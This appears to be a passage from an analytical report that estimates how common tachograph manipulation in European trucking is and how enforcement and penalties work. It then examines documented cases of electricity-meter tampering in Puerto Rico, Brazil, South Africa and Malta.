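| UK, 1998 | Expert opinion, no sample | Drivers who persistently offend by any method | 5–10% |
| UK, 1998 | Vehicles of suspect operators | Signs of past tampering | 20–40% |
| EU, 2007–08 | Nine million roadside checks | All tachograph offences | 3% |
| UK, reported in 2011 | Roadside checks, selection unknown | Fraud or manipulation | 10–20% |
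| EU, 2011 | Working assumption, no sample | Vehicles breaching tachograph rules | 2% |
| Germany, 2015 | 22,000 trucks in tachograph checks | Signs of manipulation | 25% |
| UK, 2016–17 | 223,000 roadside checks | Proven manipulation, foreign trucks only | 0.20% |
| Netherlands, 2017–18 | Various inspections | Manipulation of driving and rest times | 5–30% |
| Europe, October 2020 | 206,304 trucks | Detected manipulation | 0.16% |
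| Europe, February 2021 | 240,924 trucks | Detected manipulation | 0.33% |
| Europe, February 2022 | 210,365 trucks | Detected manipulation | 0.26% |
| Spain, February 2026 | 24,143 trucks | Misuse, fraud and manipulation | 0.93% |
| North America, 2026 | 53,271 driver inspections | Orders for tampering with electronic logs | 0.27% |

### From hit rate to prevalence

If inspectors never accuse an honest driver, then

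hit rate = prevalence among the vehicles stopped × sensitivity

If DVSA's examiners could prove one in ten cases of manipulation, a hit rate of 0.20% would mean that 2% of the vehicles they checked had a manipulated tachograph (2% × 10% = 0.20%). If they could prove half of all cases, the prevalence would be only 0.4%. The results of the 223,000 checks are equally consistent with both estimates.

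Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a roadside check, but the 400 unproven British cases give some indication of it. If all those suspicions were correct, examiners recognised 840 cheats and proved 440 of them, or 52%. That is an upper limit, because any cheats they failed to notice would lower the sensitivity. If some of the suspicions were wrong, the upper limit would be higher than 52%.

In trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*, Dutch ILT inspector Bert van Voorthuizen says that inspectors' success rate climbs towards 30% when they work out the latest method of manipulation. When the rate later drops, they infer that somebody has invented a new method, and it recovers once they have worked that one out too. If the share of stopped trucks with manipulated tachographs stays constant, a fall from 30% to 5% means that inspectors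 detect at most 17% of the manipulation at the low point, even if they caught all of it at the peak.

One in ten is therefore a reasonable guess for a period when cheats are ahead of inspectors, though it is still a guess. Van Voorthuizen's account also means that a rise or fall in the hit rate is poor evidence of a change in tampering. The 21% increase that DVSA recorded in 2016–17, for example, could reflect more tampering, better detection or a different choice of trucks to inspect.

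DVSA's 440 cases all involve foreign trucks, but the 223,000 checks include British ones. Dividing the cases by the checks therefore understates the share of foreign trucks caught and leaves out tampering by British firms. If examiners prove one case in ten, 2% of the checked vehicles would be foreign trucks with manipulated tachographs, and any British offenders would add to that.

The hit rate among foreign trucks depends on how many of them DVSA stopped, which neither news report gives. The BBC cites government figures of 400,000 trucks licensed in the UK and about 20,000 foreign ones in the country at any time. If DVSA had stopped trucks in those proportions, about 10,600 would have been foreign, and 440 cases would be a hit rate of 4.1%. With a sensitivity of 10%, this would imply that 41% of those foreign trucks had manipulated tachographs, which is hard to believe. DVSA probably stopped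 foreign trucks far more often than in proportion to their numbers. If they made up a quarter of its checks, the hit rate would be 0.8% and the implied prevalence 8%.

### Which trucks inspectors stop

To get from the vehicles that inspectors stopped to the whole fleet, let b be the prevalence among stopped vehicles divided by the prevalence in the fleet. Then

fleet prevalence = hit rate / (b × sensitivity)

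If inspectors choose trucks at random, b is 1, and it is higher if they are good at spotting suspicious ones. The table shows what a 0.20% hit rate would imply for the fleet, setting aside the problem with the foreign trucks.

| Sensitivity | Random selection (b = 1) | Stopped trucks twice as likely to be manipulated (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% |
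| 5% | 4% | 2% |

In a footnote to its 2011 assessment, the European Commission warned that inspectors may pick trucks that look suspicious, so their results could not simply be extended to the whole fleet. It thought the legal duty to carry out checks without discrimination would offset this bias. The directive governing the checks (EUR-Lex) also requires them to cover a "large and representative cross-section" of drivers and vehicles each year. But a rule against discrimination does not make a sample random. DVSA normally targets the places where it expects offenders and the vehicles it thinks most likely to offend, and it warns that the resulting figures may not represent the fleet (DVSA 2024).

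To estimate the rate for the whole fleet, the Commission assumed that breaches of the driving and rest rules were twice as common among stopped vehicles as in general. It made a smaller reduction for tachograph offences, from a hit rate of 3% to 2%, because inspectors miss many of them. If tachograph offences were also twice as common among stopped vehicles, then 4% of those vehicles were in breach and inspectors caught three-quarters of them. That detection rate may be realistic for drivers with no card in the slot, but it is very optimistic for hidden devices.

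The Commission then converted its 2% into 45,000 vehicles, but the same document gives a total of around six million vehicles with tachographs, and 2% of that is 120,000. The 45,000 may have come from the Commission's estimate that 180,000 vehicles were breaking the driving and rest rules. It says elsewhere that about a quarter of such offenders breach the tachograph rules, and a quarter of 180,000 is 45,000. The 2% itself is an assumption that the Commission made for a cost-benefit exercise rather than a finding.

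Inspectors have since become more selective. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes a week of joint checks in 13 countries in November 2025, when officers used remote readers to preselect trucks with second-generation smart tachographs. At some sites they examined only trucks from countries whose own inspectors were present. Being selective is a sensible way to catch offenders, but it makes the hit rate an even worse measure of prevalence.

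Preselection could even bias the figures downwards. A tachograph with altered software can suppress the warnings that the remote readers pick up. If officers stop only the trucks that send warnings, they will stop fewer trucks with this kind of tampering than they would by choosing at random, so b would be below 1 for it.

### The missing random sample

Britain already carries out surveys that remove selection bias. DVSA and its predecessors have run fleet compliance checks since 1997, stopping randomly selected vehicles at randomly selected sites. VOSA's *Fleet compliance checks summary report 2011 2012* compares British and foreign trucks on serious vehicle prohibitions, serious trailer prohibitions and serious traffic offences, with rates ranging from about 10% to 29%. According to DVSA's *How compliant is Britain's fleet?*, the traffic checks find tachograph and drivers' hours offences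 most often, but a driver can commit either without tampering.

The agency ran one of these surveys in 2016–17, the same year as its 440 proven cases. DVSA's *Fleet compliance check summary report, 2016 to 2017* (2017) covers both domestic and foreign trucks. A separate count of manipulated tachographs from that sample would be more useful than most of the figures above, but no such count appears to have been published for any year, in Britain or elsewhere.

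Random selection would not solve the problem of sensitivity, because examiners who cannot detect altered software would still miss it. A convincing study would pick trucks at random and send each one to a trusted workshop, where specialists would open the tachograph and test its software. If the true prevalence is 2% and the specialists miss nothing, a sample of about 3,000 trucks would be enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. Taking that many trucks off the road for a forensic examination would be expensive and unpopular, which may be why no government seems to have run such a study.

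Without such a study, a few percent is probably the best guess. ROADPOL's hit rates imply a prevalence of 1.6% to 3.3% if police find one case in ten and stop trucks roughly at random. The opinions of Anderson's experts suggest a similar figure. If 5–10% of British drivers were persistent offenders, and tampering was as common among them as among the convictions in his survey (about 30%), then 1.5–3% of drivers were persistently tampering. The agreement is weak evidence, because the first estimate depends on an untested assumption about the share of cases police find and the second on opinions from the 1990s. A hit rate of 0.20% would also fit a prevalence of 0.5% if inspectors find two cases in five, or 8% if they find one in forty.

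Tampering is also spread unevenly across the fleet, which an average hides. DVSA suspected that haulage bosses were behind many of the devices, because the devices are complicated to install and examiners often found them in several trucks from the same company. Anderson mentions one operator with more than a dozen tachograph convictions and over 500 trucks. If firms that own 5% of the fleet manipulate 40% of their trucks and all other firms are honest, 2% of the fleet is manipulated, but an inspector will find widespread tampering at those firms and none at any other.

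## What tachograph checks and penalties achieved

Inspectors look for manipulation by checking the tachograph's memory, its seals and outside records such as toll data. Most EU countries check more driving than the law requires, and some now impose heavy fines. It is hard to tell whether these checks and fines have reduced tampering, because nobody has counted manipulated tachographs consistently for long enough.

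### How inspectors find manipulation

The quickest place to look for tampering is the tachograph's memory. If a driver puts a magnet on the motion sensor at 80 km/h, the tachograph records an instant stop. Stopping from that speed in one second would take a force of more than twice the truck's weight, which no truck's brakes and tyres can produce. In its 2011 assessment, the European Commission listed such impossible braking and acceleration as a trace of manipulation, along with broken seals on the motion sensor and unusual events in the vehicle unit's log. But the unit is only required to keep second-by-second speeds for the last 24 hours in which the truck was moving, so the record of the sudden stop may be gone after another week of driving. And a device that removes one in ten of the sensor's pulses makes the truck seem to slow by only 8 km/h, which looks like ordinary braking.

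Officers seldom see the device itself at the roadside because they cannot easily reach it. A workshop can, but its check is only reliable if the workshop is honest. Officers also have little time. In 2011, reading a driver card took one to five minutes, while downloading the vehicle unit could take from 15 minutes to an hour. Officers often checked only the card, although the unit holds more complete data and gives them a better chance of finding fraud.

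Comparing the tachograph's data with outside records avoids some of these problems. If toll data put a truck at two places 200 km apart within two and a half hours, but its tachograph shows one hour of driving and ninety minutes of rest, the tachograph record is false, whichever part of the device somebody attacked. Altered tachograph software cannot change the data the toll company stored.

Countries use different records to check truck journeys, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. Dutch inspectors prefer to visit a haulage firm and go through its delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. Germany chose fleet management systems that reconcile tachograph data with fuel, deliveries and payroll, and its road charges for trucks supply further data. British enforcers check a sample of logged journeys against number-plate camera records and look more closely at firms whose journeys don't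 match. Italian authorities use toll data to prosecute drivers whose average speed was above the limit.

Drivers and firms have found ways around these checks too. Trucks often park just before Italian toll booths, presumably to lower their average speed. A driver who works between France and the Netherlands can keep his papers at a French depot, where Dutch inspectors cannot inspect them. Anderson also observes that when the authorities order a firm to produce its records, a suspiciously timed fire may destroy its office. Cameras and toll booths are harder for firms to tamper with, but they identify the truck, not the driver, so they cannot expose a borrowed card on their own.

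### Choosing which trucks to stop

Officers can now read a smart tachograph by radio while the truck drives past. ILT, the Dutch transport inspectorate, tried out three sets of equipment for this. Its short film about the trial, *Pilots DSRC smart tacho* (2021), shows inspectors at the side of a motorway. One reads a passing truck's current speed, the time, the driver's activity and the status of the driver card. If something looks wrong, such as an empty card slot or a speed of zero from a moving truck, a colleague farther along stops the truck.

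The zero-speed test is good because it compares the tachograph with what the inspector can see. It should catch a magnet, but it would not catch altered software that transmits the true speed and stores a false one. ILT did not report how many of the trucks it selected were in breach. EU law has required member states to provide their inspectors with such equipment since August 2024.

The European Labour Authority, an EU agency that coordinates joint inspections across borders, has published results from weeks in which officers used these readers. Its *420 trucks and buses checked* describes one of these weeks, when Belgian police used the readers at Wetteren. By November 2025, remote selection was a main feature of the inspections, according to trans.info's *Break the rules?*. The table also includes a third week, from the agency's *More than 770 violations detected in cross border road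 transport inspections*.

| Joint inspections | Vehicles checked | Infringements | "Clean" checks | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week with remote readers at Wetteren | 420 | 208 | 170 (40%) | Over €240,000 |
| Week in eleven countries | 564 | 774 | About a third | Over €210,000 |
| Thirteen countries, November 2025 | 368 | 376 | 56 (15%) | Over €172,000 |

The low share of clean checks in November 2025 is consistent with better selection of trucks, but the figures are too rough to prove it. In the first week, 170 of 420 checks were clean, which implies problems with the other 250 vehicles, yet officers reported only 208 infringements. Countries evidently define a clean check differently, as trans.info warns. The infringements also include missing documents and undeclared work, which no tachograph reader can detect. The totals combine trucks selected by radio with trucks selected in other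 ways, so they do not show how much the readers helped.

### European checks in 2021 and 2022

EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days and report the results every two years. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) gives the totals for 2021–22. Tampering is a small part of the offences, which also include missed breaks and missing records.

| | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
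|---|---|---|
| Share of working days checked | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Vehicles checked at the roadside | 4.11 million | 3.56 million |
| Firms checked at their premises | 58,300 | 84,128 |
| Offences per 100 days checked, roadside | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 days checked, premises | 2.59 | 3.81 |
| Officers with training in digital tachograph analysis | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Units of analysis equipment | 13,031 | 8,336 |

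The share of days checked was well above the minimum but below the 6.3% of 2015–16. Six countries missed the minimum. The number of officers involved in checks rose to 60,040, but fewer than three in ten had training in analysing digital tachograph data. Germany, Italy and Portugal supplied almost three-quarters of the officers, and only about one in nine of their officers had this training. The amount of equipment fell by more than a third. The Commission described this as a continuing decline in enforcement capacity.

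The European Commission takes the higher offence rate at company premises as confirmation that checks there are more efficient. This is plausible, since inspectors at a firm's office have more time and more documents, but the national figures in the Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) make it less certain. Dutch inspectors found 16.80 offences per 100 days at premises and 0.64 at the roadside, while Austrian inspectors found 0.83 at premises and 7.70 at the roadside. Inspectors may also visit firms they already suspect, which would raise the offence rate at premises.

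Visits are rare in any case. In 2011 the EU had about 930,000 haulage and coach operators. If that number has stayed about the same, the 42,000 or so visits a year would mean one visit per firm every 22 years on average.

More checks do not necessarily lead to more detection. Romania checked 21.3% of working days, by far the highest share in the EU, and found 0.18 offences per 100 days. The Netherlands checked 4.1% and found 11.80, about 65 times the Romanian rate. Romanian drivers may be more law-abiding, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Romania also reported having no equipment for analysing tachograph data, which suggests that its checks were less thorough.

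Member states had until the end of September 2025 to submit their figures for 2023–24. The Commission does not appear to have published its report on them by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026), adopted in April, introduced a new standard form for the national reports.

### What offenders pay

Penalties have varied widely between countries. In 2011 the European Commission found that Malta's fine for the most serious infringements was €58.23, while Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland had fines of at least €5,000. Only 15 of the 27 member states explicitly allowed officers to immobilise the vehicle, and seven provided for prison. Some countries did not treat manipulating a tachograph as one of the most serious offences, and the Commission thought that people there were not deterred from doing it.

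Penalties still differ between countries. Dutch fines now range from €100 to €10,375, while in Estonia the maximum fine for failing to use the tachograph or damaging it is €400, according to the European Commission. Lithuania raised its penalties two- to fivefold in 2022 and now treats driving on another person's card as seriously as manipulation. EU law also counts tachograph fraud among the most serious infringements, for which a haulier can lose the "good repute" it needs to keep its licence. It is unclear how often authorities impose that sanction.

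One German case from the joint inspections of November 2025 drew a much tougher response. Officers at a roadside check found a complex device for manipulating a truck's tachograph. They kept the truck out of operation until it fully complied with the rules and they had received a security deposit of €30,000, trans.info reports. A deposit addresses Britain's problem with foreign drivers who never appeared in court, because the authorities already hold the money.

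Fines for separate offences can also add up. In November 2026 Danish police fined the driver of a German-registered truck 108,000 kroner (about €14,500) for driving with an illegal tachograph and making sixteen trips without inserting his driver card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026). The total equals eighteen fines at Denmark's top rate for a single offence by a driver, which is 6,000 kroner. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) put the possible fines at €14,000 or more for a driver found using a borrowed card during a check in The Hague.

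Police in other countries stop the driver before the penalty is settled. Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026) reports that Austrian police who suspected a Polish driver of manipulation counted 34 offences, took a deposit of several thousand euros and barred him from driving on. In Spain, the Guardia Civil arrested two drivers on suspicion of falsifying records, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). News outlets prefer dramatic cases, so the typical penalty is probably lighter.

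Collecting the penalty can matter more than its size. Until March 2018, British officers could issue a fine on the spot only for an offence in progress. If they found an older offence in the truck's or driver's records, they had to prosecute months later, and foreign drivers often did not appear in court. Britain then allowed roadside fines for these recorded offences, and *Monitoring and Metering* reports that the number of fines rose almost tenfold. Anderson calls this legal change the real fix. It did make the penalty harder to avoid, but the increase covers fines for all such offences and does not show whether drivers later tampered less.

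Drivers could also escape punishment after crossing a border. A Dutch officer who found proof that a driver had misused his tachograph in Germany could not always punish him. The Netherlands complained to the European Commission, and an EU regulation closed this gap in 2024. Countries can now penalise a tachograph offence committed elsewhere, provided that nobody has already done so.

### Whether tampering pays

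Suppose a truck costs €150,000 a year to run and €50,000 of that goes on the driver, in line with the European Commission's figure of 30–40% for staff costs as a share of a haulier's total. If a manipulated tachograph lets him work 20% longer for the same pay, the firm saves €10,000 a year. If the device costs €3,000 and lasts three years, it costs €1,000 a year. By the owner's calculation from the beginning, in which tampering pays when G > p × F + C / L, the expected penalty (p × F) then has to exceed €9,000 a year to make tampering unprofitable.

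EU countries checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in two years, and about six million vehicles had tachographs in 2010. That is roughly 0.3 checks per vehicle per year, entered in the table as a 30% chance of being checked in a year.

| Chance that a check finds the device | Chance of being caught in a year | Expected yearly cost of a €5,000 penalty | Expected yearly cost of a €30,000 penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
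|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | €150 | €900 | €300,000 |
| 50% | 15% | €750 | €4,500 | €60,000 |

On these assumptions, tampering is profitable in every case shown. Even if every check found the device, the penalty would have to reach €30,000 to remove the profit. Better detection helps more than a moderate increase in fines, since raising the share of checks that find the device from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by four-fifths.

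The example may exaggerate the gain. If the firm pays its driver for the extra hours, it benefits only from using the truck more. The example also leaves out the cost of an immobilised truck and a late delivery. Losing its licence would cost the firm even more. A firm with ten trucks that each earn a profit of €10,000 a year would lose €300,000 over three years, which is enough to deter it from manipulating the tachograph in one truck even at the lower detection rate. If revocation is a real prospect, it could therefore deter a firm that a fine would not.

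The formula also assumes that whoever gains from tampering bears the penalty, which isn't always true in trucking. The European Commission noted that some countries had no criminal liability for companies, so a driver could face a criminal penalty for following his employer's instructions while the company could not. Few countries had penalties for customers who set delivery times that a driver could not legally meet, and those few did not apply them.

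### Whether tampering fell

No available data show that tampering fell. In 2011 the European Commission had no historical figures on tachograph fraud, but it set a goal of eliminating the most serious infringements by 2020 and planned to measure progress through the member states' reports.

The goal was not met. The European Commission reports that manipulation and misuse made up about 6% of roadside offences in 2021–22, up from 4% in the previous two years. Multiplying these shares by the total number of roadside offences gives about 92,000 cases, up from 54,000, even though officers checked 13% fewer vehicles. Rounding could explain only some of the increase. But the category includes procedural evasion as well as tampering, and countries may have become better at finding both.

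The number of offences recorded can depend heavily on inspectors' choices. Tachograph offences found at company premises, including malfunctions, rose from 26,926 to 192,810 in two years, but drivers and firms are unlikely to have committed seven times as many. Over the same period, the Netherlands raised the share of its checks carried out at premises from 14% to 69%, and more than half of the offences it found there involved the tachograph.

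Bulgaria told the Commission that higher penalties for some offences had deterred drivers and reduced traffic offences. That may be true, but the results of its tachograph and driving-time checks don't support the claim. The checks found about 0.1 offences per 100 days in 2019–20 and 0.2 in 2021–22. Both rates are so low that they probably reflect how Bulgaria checks more than how its drivers behave.

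The European figures also don't show whether satellite positioning has helped, because only 2% of the vehicles that officers stopped in 2021–22 had a smart tachograph. Another 83% had an earlier digital model, and 12% still used paper charts.

The older dispute over whether the first digital tachographs reduced fraud also remains unsettled. The European Commission, citing the enforcement community, credited the digital device with "tamper-proof" recording and a lower risk of fraud. "Tamper-proof" was too strong, because the same assessment described tampering with magnets and forged seals. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that encryption and signed data made some of the old tricks harder and gave inspectors files that a firm could not secretly rewrite.

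In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson argues that Europe needed more enforcement, not new technology. Experienced inspectors could sense when something was wrong with a paper chart, but the digital system reduced much of the chart's detail to a signal of whether the driver had broken the rules. The fourteen-year changeover also helped pairs of drivers who swapped trucks halfway. If one truck was old and the other new, each driver could record five hours on a paper chart and five on a card, and no longer risked mixing up two charts when an officer stopped him.

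Anderson is persuasive on procedural evasion, but on tampering both sides rely largely on what officials told them. For years, police stopped trucks with paper and digital tachographs on the same roads and could have compared how often they found each type manipulated. Trucks in cross-border work had to stop using paper charts by the end of 2024, so most of the opportunity to make that comparison has gone.

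## How electricity meters are defeated and how often

Utilities can compare the amount of electricity they send out with the amount their customers' meters record, a check that has no equivalent for tachographs. The gap sets an upper limit on theft, but meter tampering accounts for only part of it. The rest includes technical losses (heat in the wires), billing errors and illegal connections that never pass through a meter.

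### From current and voltage to a bill

A smart meter measures the voltage of the supply and the current flowing through it many times a second. Its processor multiplies each pair of measurements to get the power at that moment, and adds up the results. If v is the voltage, i the current and Δt the time between measurements, the recorded energy is

E = k × Σ (v × i × Δt)

Here k is the meter's calibration setting, which equals 1 when correct. A heater that draws 10 amperes at 230 volts uses 2.3 kilowatts, so the meter should record 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour. If someone lowers k to 0.4, the meter records 0.92 kWh and the customer pays 60% less.

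The meter sends its readings to the utility by radio or over the power lines. Malta's meters use the power lines and transmit daily, according to National Audit Office Malta's *Smart and RF meters’ contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021). The utility can also use the link to change a meter's tariff, convert it to prepayment or operate its cut-off switch. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that the Italian utility ENEL, which started installing smart meters in 2001, wanted them mainly to deal with theft. In parts of southern Italy, gangsters had threatened the staff it sent to disconnect customers who did not pay. National security agencies took an interest in these meters because an attacker could use the remote cut-off switches to black out a whole country's homes.

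A meter may also have an optical port, which technicians use to diagnose faults on site by connecting a laptop over infrared light. Anyone with the right credentials may be able to change the meter's settings through this port.

People can attack the meter at several points between the supply and the bill.

| Attack | Part affected | Why the customer pays less |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring around the meter | Connection to the supply | Some of the current never passes the sensor |
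| Disturbing the sensor | Current sensor | The measured current is too low |
| Changing the settings | Stored calibration and configuration | The meter converts correct measurements into too little energy |
| Altering the electronics | Circuits in or beside the meter | Added parts suppress the measurement |
| Abusing prepayment codes | Credit counter | The meter measures correctly but holds credit nobody paid for |

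Wiring around the meter is the crudest attack. It also defeats the cut-off switch, because the switch can only interrupt current that flows through it. An illegal connection to the mains does not involve the meter at all, so making meters harder to tamper with cannot prevent it. Both methods are dangerous. In Britain, interference with gas and electricity meters leads to one death every ten days, according to the energy regulator Ofgem (2025).

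### Changed settings in Puerto Rico

The FBI described the Puerto Rico fraud in its May 2010 bulletin as the first known case of criminals compromising smart meters. The utility had asked for help in 2009 with theft it thought was related to its new meters. The FBI believed that the people altering the meters connected a laptop to the optical port and changed the settings for recording consumption, using software available on the internet. The converter they needed cost about $400. They did not have to open or remove the meter, so an inspector looking for a broken seal would have found nothing wrong.

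Security consultants Tom Liston and Don Weber of InGuardians told KrebsOnSecurity that such attacks were possible because many smart meters did little to protect the credentials needed to change their settings. Some meters, they said, sent the security code unencrypted from one component to another. The FBI suspected former employees of the manufacturer, who may not have needed to exploit this weakness because they could have known the credentials already.

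Other customers used strong magnets, as truck drivers did on tachographs. They placed a magnet on the meter at night, when the air conditioning was running, and removed it during working hours, when a technician might come. The meter kept supplying power but stopped measuring it. The FBI did not explain why this worked, but some meters sense current with a small transformer, and a strong magnet can saturate its iron core and weaken its signal.

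Altering a home meter cost $300 to $1,000, which was cheap for a saving of 50% to 75% on every bill. Residential customers of the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA) paid an average of about $86 a month in the 2009 financial year, according to figures in *Darkness Visible* (Marxuach, 2010), a study of the utility's finances. A customer with that bill would have recovered the cost in five months to two years. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* points out that electricity cost about twice as much in Puerto Rico as on the United States mainland, where many customers would have had too little to gain from tampering.

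According to the bulletin, the utility found in a spot check that about 10% of meters had been altered, and the FBI estimated that the utility could be losing up to $400 million a year to the fraud.

### How far to trust the Puerto Rico figures

The FBI sent its bulletin only to selected people in industry and law enforcement. KrebsOnSecurity published extracts from its copy on 9 April 2012, nearly two years later. Other reports, including The Register's *FBI frets about dumb security in smart meters*, were based on those extracts, so they do not independently confirm the figures. The FBI had not named the utility. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, concluded that it was PREPA because no other power company on the island was nearly large enough to lose $400 million a year. PREPA did not respond to his questions.

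A presentation by PREPA supports his conclusion but weakens the loss figure. In December 2009, five months before the bulletin, Miguel Cordero presented the utility's plans to Puerto Rico's chamber of commerce. *Programa para la Reducción de Costos de Energía* ("Energy cost reduction programme"; Cordero, 2009) gave "$400 millones al año" ($400 million a year) on a page about electricity theft in general. The FBI probably took its figure from the utility. If so, the figure covered every kind of theft, including illegal connections and older methods of tampering, and was later presented as an estimate of smart-meter fraud.

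Judging by PREPA's accounts, $400 million also looks too high for theft through smart meters alone. Marxuach calculates that the utility lost or could not account for 3,247 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in the 2009 financial year, including technical losses. That was 14.9% of its supply, worth $699 million at its average price. Theft of $400 million would have been 57% of that value, which is plausible for theft of all kinds, since the typical publicly owned US utility lost only about 4% of its electricity.

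The spot check gives a lower figure. If 10% of all PREPA's customers, including businesses, had altered meters that cut their bills by 50% to 75%, the utility would have lost about $210 million to $320 million a year. If only households had altered meters, the loss would have been $70 million to $110 million. Both estimates assume that these customers used as much electricity as others of their type. Heavy users have more to gain from tampering, so the true loss could have been higher, but reaching $400 million would have required many heavy users with altered meters.

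PREPA's losses also grew too little to include a new fraud of that size. They rose by 493 GWh between 2003 and 2009, worth about $106 million at the 2009 price. If smart-meter fraud cost $400 million, most of it must have replaced older theft.

The 10% is more useful than the loss figure because it comes from an examination of meters. But the published extracts do not include the number of meters checked or how the utility chose them. If it chose them at random, the 10% would imply about 146,000 altered meters among PREPA's 1.46 million customers. As with roadside checks of trucks, the true share would be lower if the utility picked suspicious customers, and higher if its technicians missed altered settings.

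The FBI had "medium confidence" in its forecast that this kind of fraud would spread as more utilities installed smart meters. That rating did not cover the 10% or $400 million figures.

### A hidden switch in Brazil

In southern Brazil in the early 2010s, fraudsters hid their equipment in large customers' test blocks. A test block is a set of switches next to the meter that lets technicians disconnect the meter for maintenance without interrupting the supply. When the switches are closed, current bypasses the meter's sensors and goes unrecorded. A technician normally has to break a traceable seal to reach the switches.

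The fraudsters fitted the blocks with a small circuit board, a radio receiver and relays, and buried them in epoxy resin that looked like the original. The customer could close the contacts by remote control from up to about 150 metres away. Neither the seal nor the casing showed any sign of tampering. The device worked much like the interruptor that truck drivers operated with a key fob, and it let the customer restore a normal reading before an inspection.

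The utility first noticed that about ten medium-sized factories within 50 kilometres of each other had sharply reduced their consumption over two months. Their meters showed normal voltage but no current at certain times. This was not suspicious by itself, because some factories in the area ran their own generators when electricity was most expensive. The utility could tell from its overall figures that power was going missing, but its staff checked the lines and found nothing unusual.

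The fraudsters exposed the tampering by mistakenly soldering one relay to a voltage connection instead of a current connection. Two months after the utility noticed the missing power, a routine remote check of one customer's meter showed current without voltage on one of the three phases, which almost never happens. Technicians replaced the meter and test block and took the originals to a laboratory, where they had to break open the bottom of the block to find the added electronics.

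Police and utility staff then found four more altered blocks. At one factory, the recorded current had been below 100 amperes per phase and nearly constant all day. After the utility removed the device, the recorded current averaged 300 to 400 amperes and varied with the factory's work. The meter had therefore failed to record at least two-thirds of the consumption. Investigators estimated that the five customers had cost the utility about $1 million in six months.

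The soldering mistake helped investigators find a fraud that ordinary inspections could not detect. Five cases do not give a tampering rate, and other blocks with correctly soldered relays may have gone undetected. But the fraud shows that an intact seal on a meter is not enough if somebody can alter an approved component connected to the meter.

### Prepayment meters and their codes

With a prepayment meter, a customer can cheat without changing any measurement. South African customers mostly buy credit as a 20-digit number and type it into the meter. The number is an encrypted instruction, for example to dispense 50 kWh. To prevent customers from sharing it, each meter has its own key. In the early system, a vending machine derived that key by encrypting the meter's identity number with a master key for the neighbourhood:

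meter key = encrypt(meter number, neighbourhood master key)

Each code also includes a serial or random number, so that the meter can reject a code it has already accepted.

*Monitoring and Metering* describes how this design failed in South Africa, usually through faults that people found by accident. In Soweto, children noticed that one make of meter went to its maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. They began throwing steel chains over the high-voltage lines to cause the same drop and give the whole neighbourhood credit. Nobody had tested the meters for this because the specification didn't require it. The manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went out of business.

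Other makes had errors in how they handled codes and prices. One stored only the serial number of the last code, so a customer with two codes could use them alternately without limit. Another accepted a copy of a code that the customer had already returned for a refund. A third sold electricity by value rather than quantity, and vending staff discovered they could set the price so low that a small payment lasted almost forever. Customers and staff could exploit these faults without opening the meter or breaking its encryption.

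Criminals also stole vending machines and sold codes in competition with the utility, a practice known as ghost vending. Each machine contained the master key, so stopping a stolen one generally meant changing the key in every local meter. The industry later moved the keys to central servers, which issue codes to shops, cash machines and phones. Neighbourhood stores no longer had to hold a master key, but a breach of the central system could affect far more meters.

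Eskom, South Africa's national utility, disclosed in December 2024 that somebody had used its online vending system to issue illegal codes. TechCentral reports that the fraud involved hacking into Eskom's internal systems and that some employees were apparently involved. Eskom could not estimate its exposure because it did not know how many illegal codes were in circulation or how much electricity they were worth.

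BusinessTech's *Eskom reins in huge prepaid electricity blunder* (2025) reports that Eskom had largely contained the breach by September 2025. In January 2026, Eskom reported no new breaches and said its countermeasures included tighter access controls and monthly fraud checks, according to Polity's *Eskom reports no new breaches in online vending system* (2026).

A meter that receives one of these codes works as designed. The code is correctly encrypted for that meter, and inspecting the meter's seals and electronics would show no tampering. Driving on somebody else's genuine tachograph card is similar, although the Eskom fraud began inside the organisation that was supposed to enforce the rule.

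### How many smart meters people have tampered with

Malta provides some of the best evidence because its utility, Enemalta, replaced almost all of the country's electricity meters within a few years. In February 2014 the government was dealing with about 1,000 tampered smart meters in homes and businesses, according to The Malta Independent (2014). Enemalta had 261,187 smart meters connected by the end of that year, so the known cases were about 0.4% of the total.

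The true share was probably higher. The Malta Independent's *Man jailed two years for tampering with smart meters* (2014) reports that a police inspector told the court officers had not yet checked every suspected meter. The tampering was also hard to detect. Enemalta sent some of the meters to ENEL in Italy, whose technology it uses, but ENEL's specialists initially found nothing wrong, and only further investigation revealed the alterations. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta head of accounts used tampered smart meter* reports that a tampered meter in the former head of accounts' home cut his recorded consumption by more than half and stayed in place from February 2011 until 2014.

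Malta's auditors also published figures for Enemalta's "apparent losses", which are the electricity it supplied but did not bill, excluding technical losses. They consist mainly of theft and billing errors.

| Year | Apparent losses (GWh) | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 156 | 7.64% |
| 2012 | 200 | 9.25% |
| 2013 | 187 | 8.76% |
| 2014 | 111 | 5.20% |
| 2016 | 18 | 0.78% |
| 2019 | 37 | 1.42% |

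The known tampering explains very little of the losses before 2014. Malta's total electricity supply in 2013 averaged about 7,800 kWh per account. If 1,000 average customers had each hidden 75% of that amount, the total would have been about 6 GWh, or 3% of that year's apparent losses. Either the known cases included some very large businesses, or most of the losses came from undiscovered tampering, illegal connections and billing errors. The energy minister put theft at 10% of consumption, which is more than all the apparent losses the auditors recorded for 2013.

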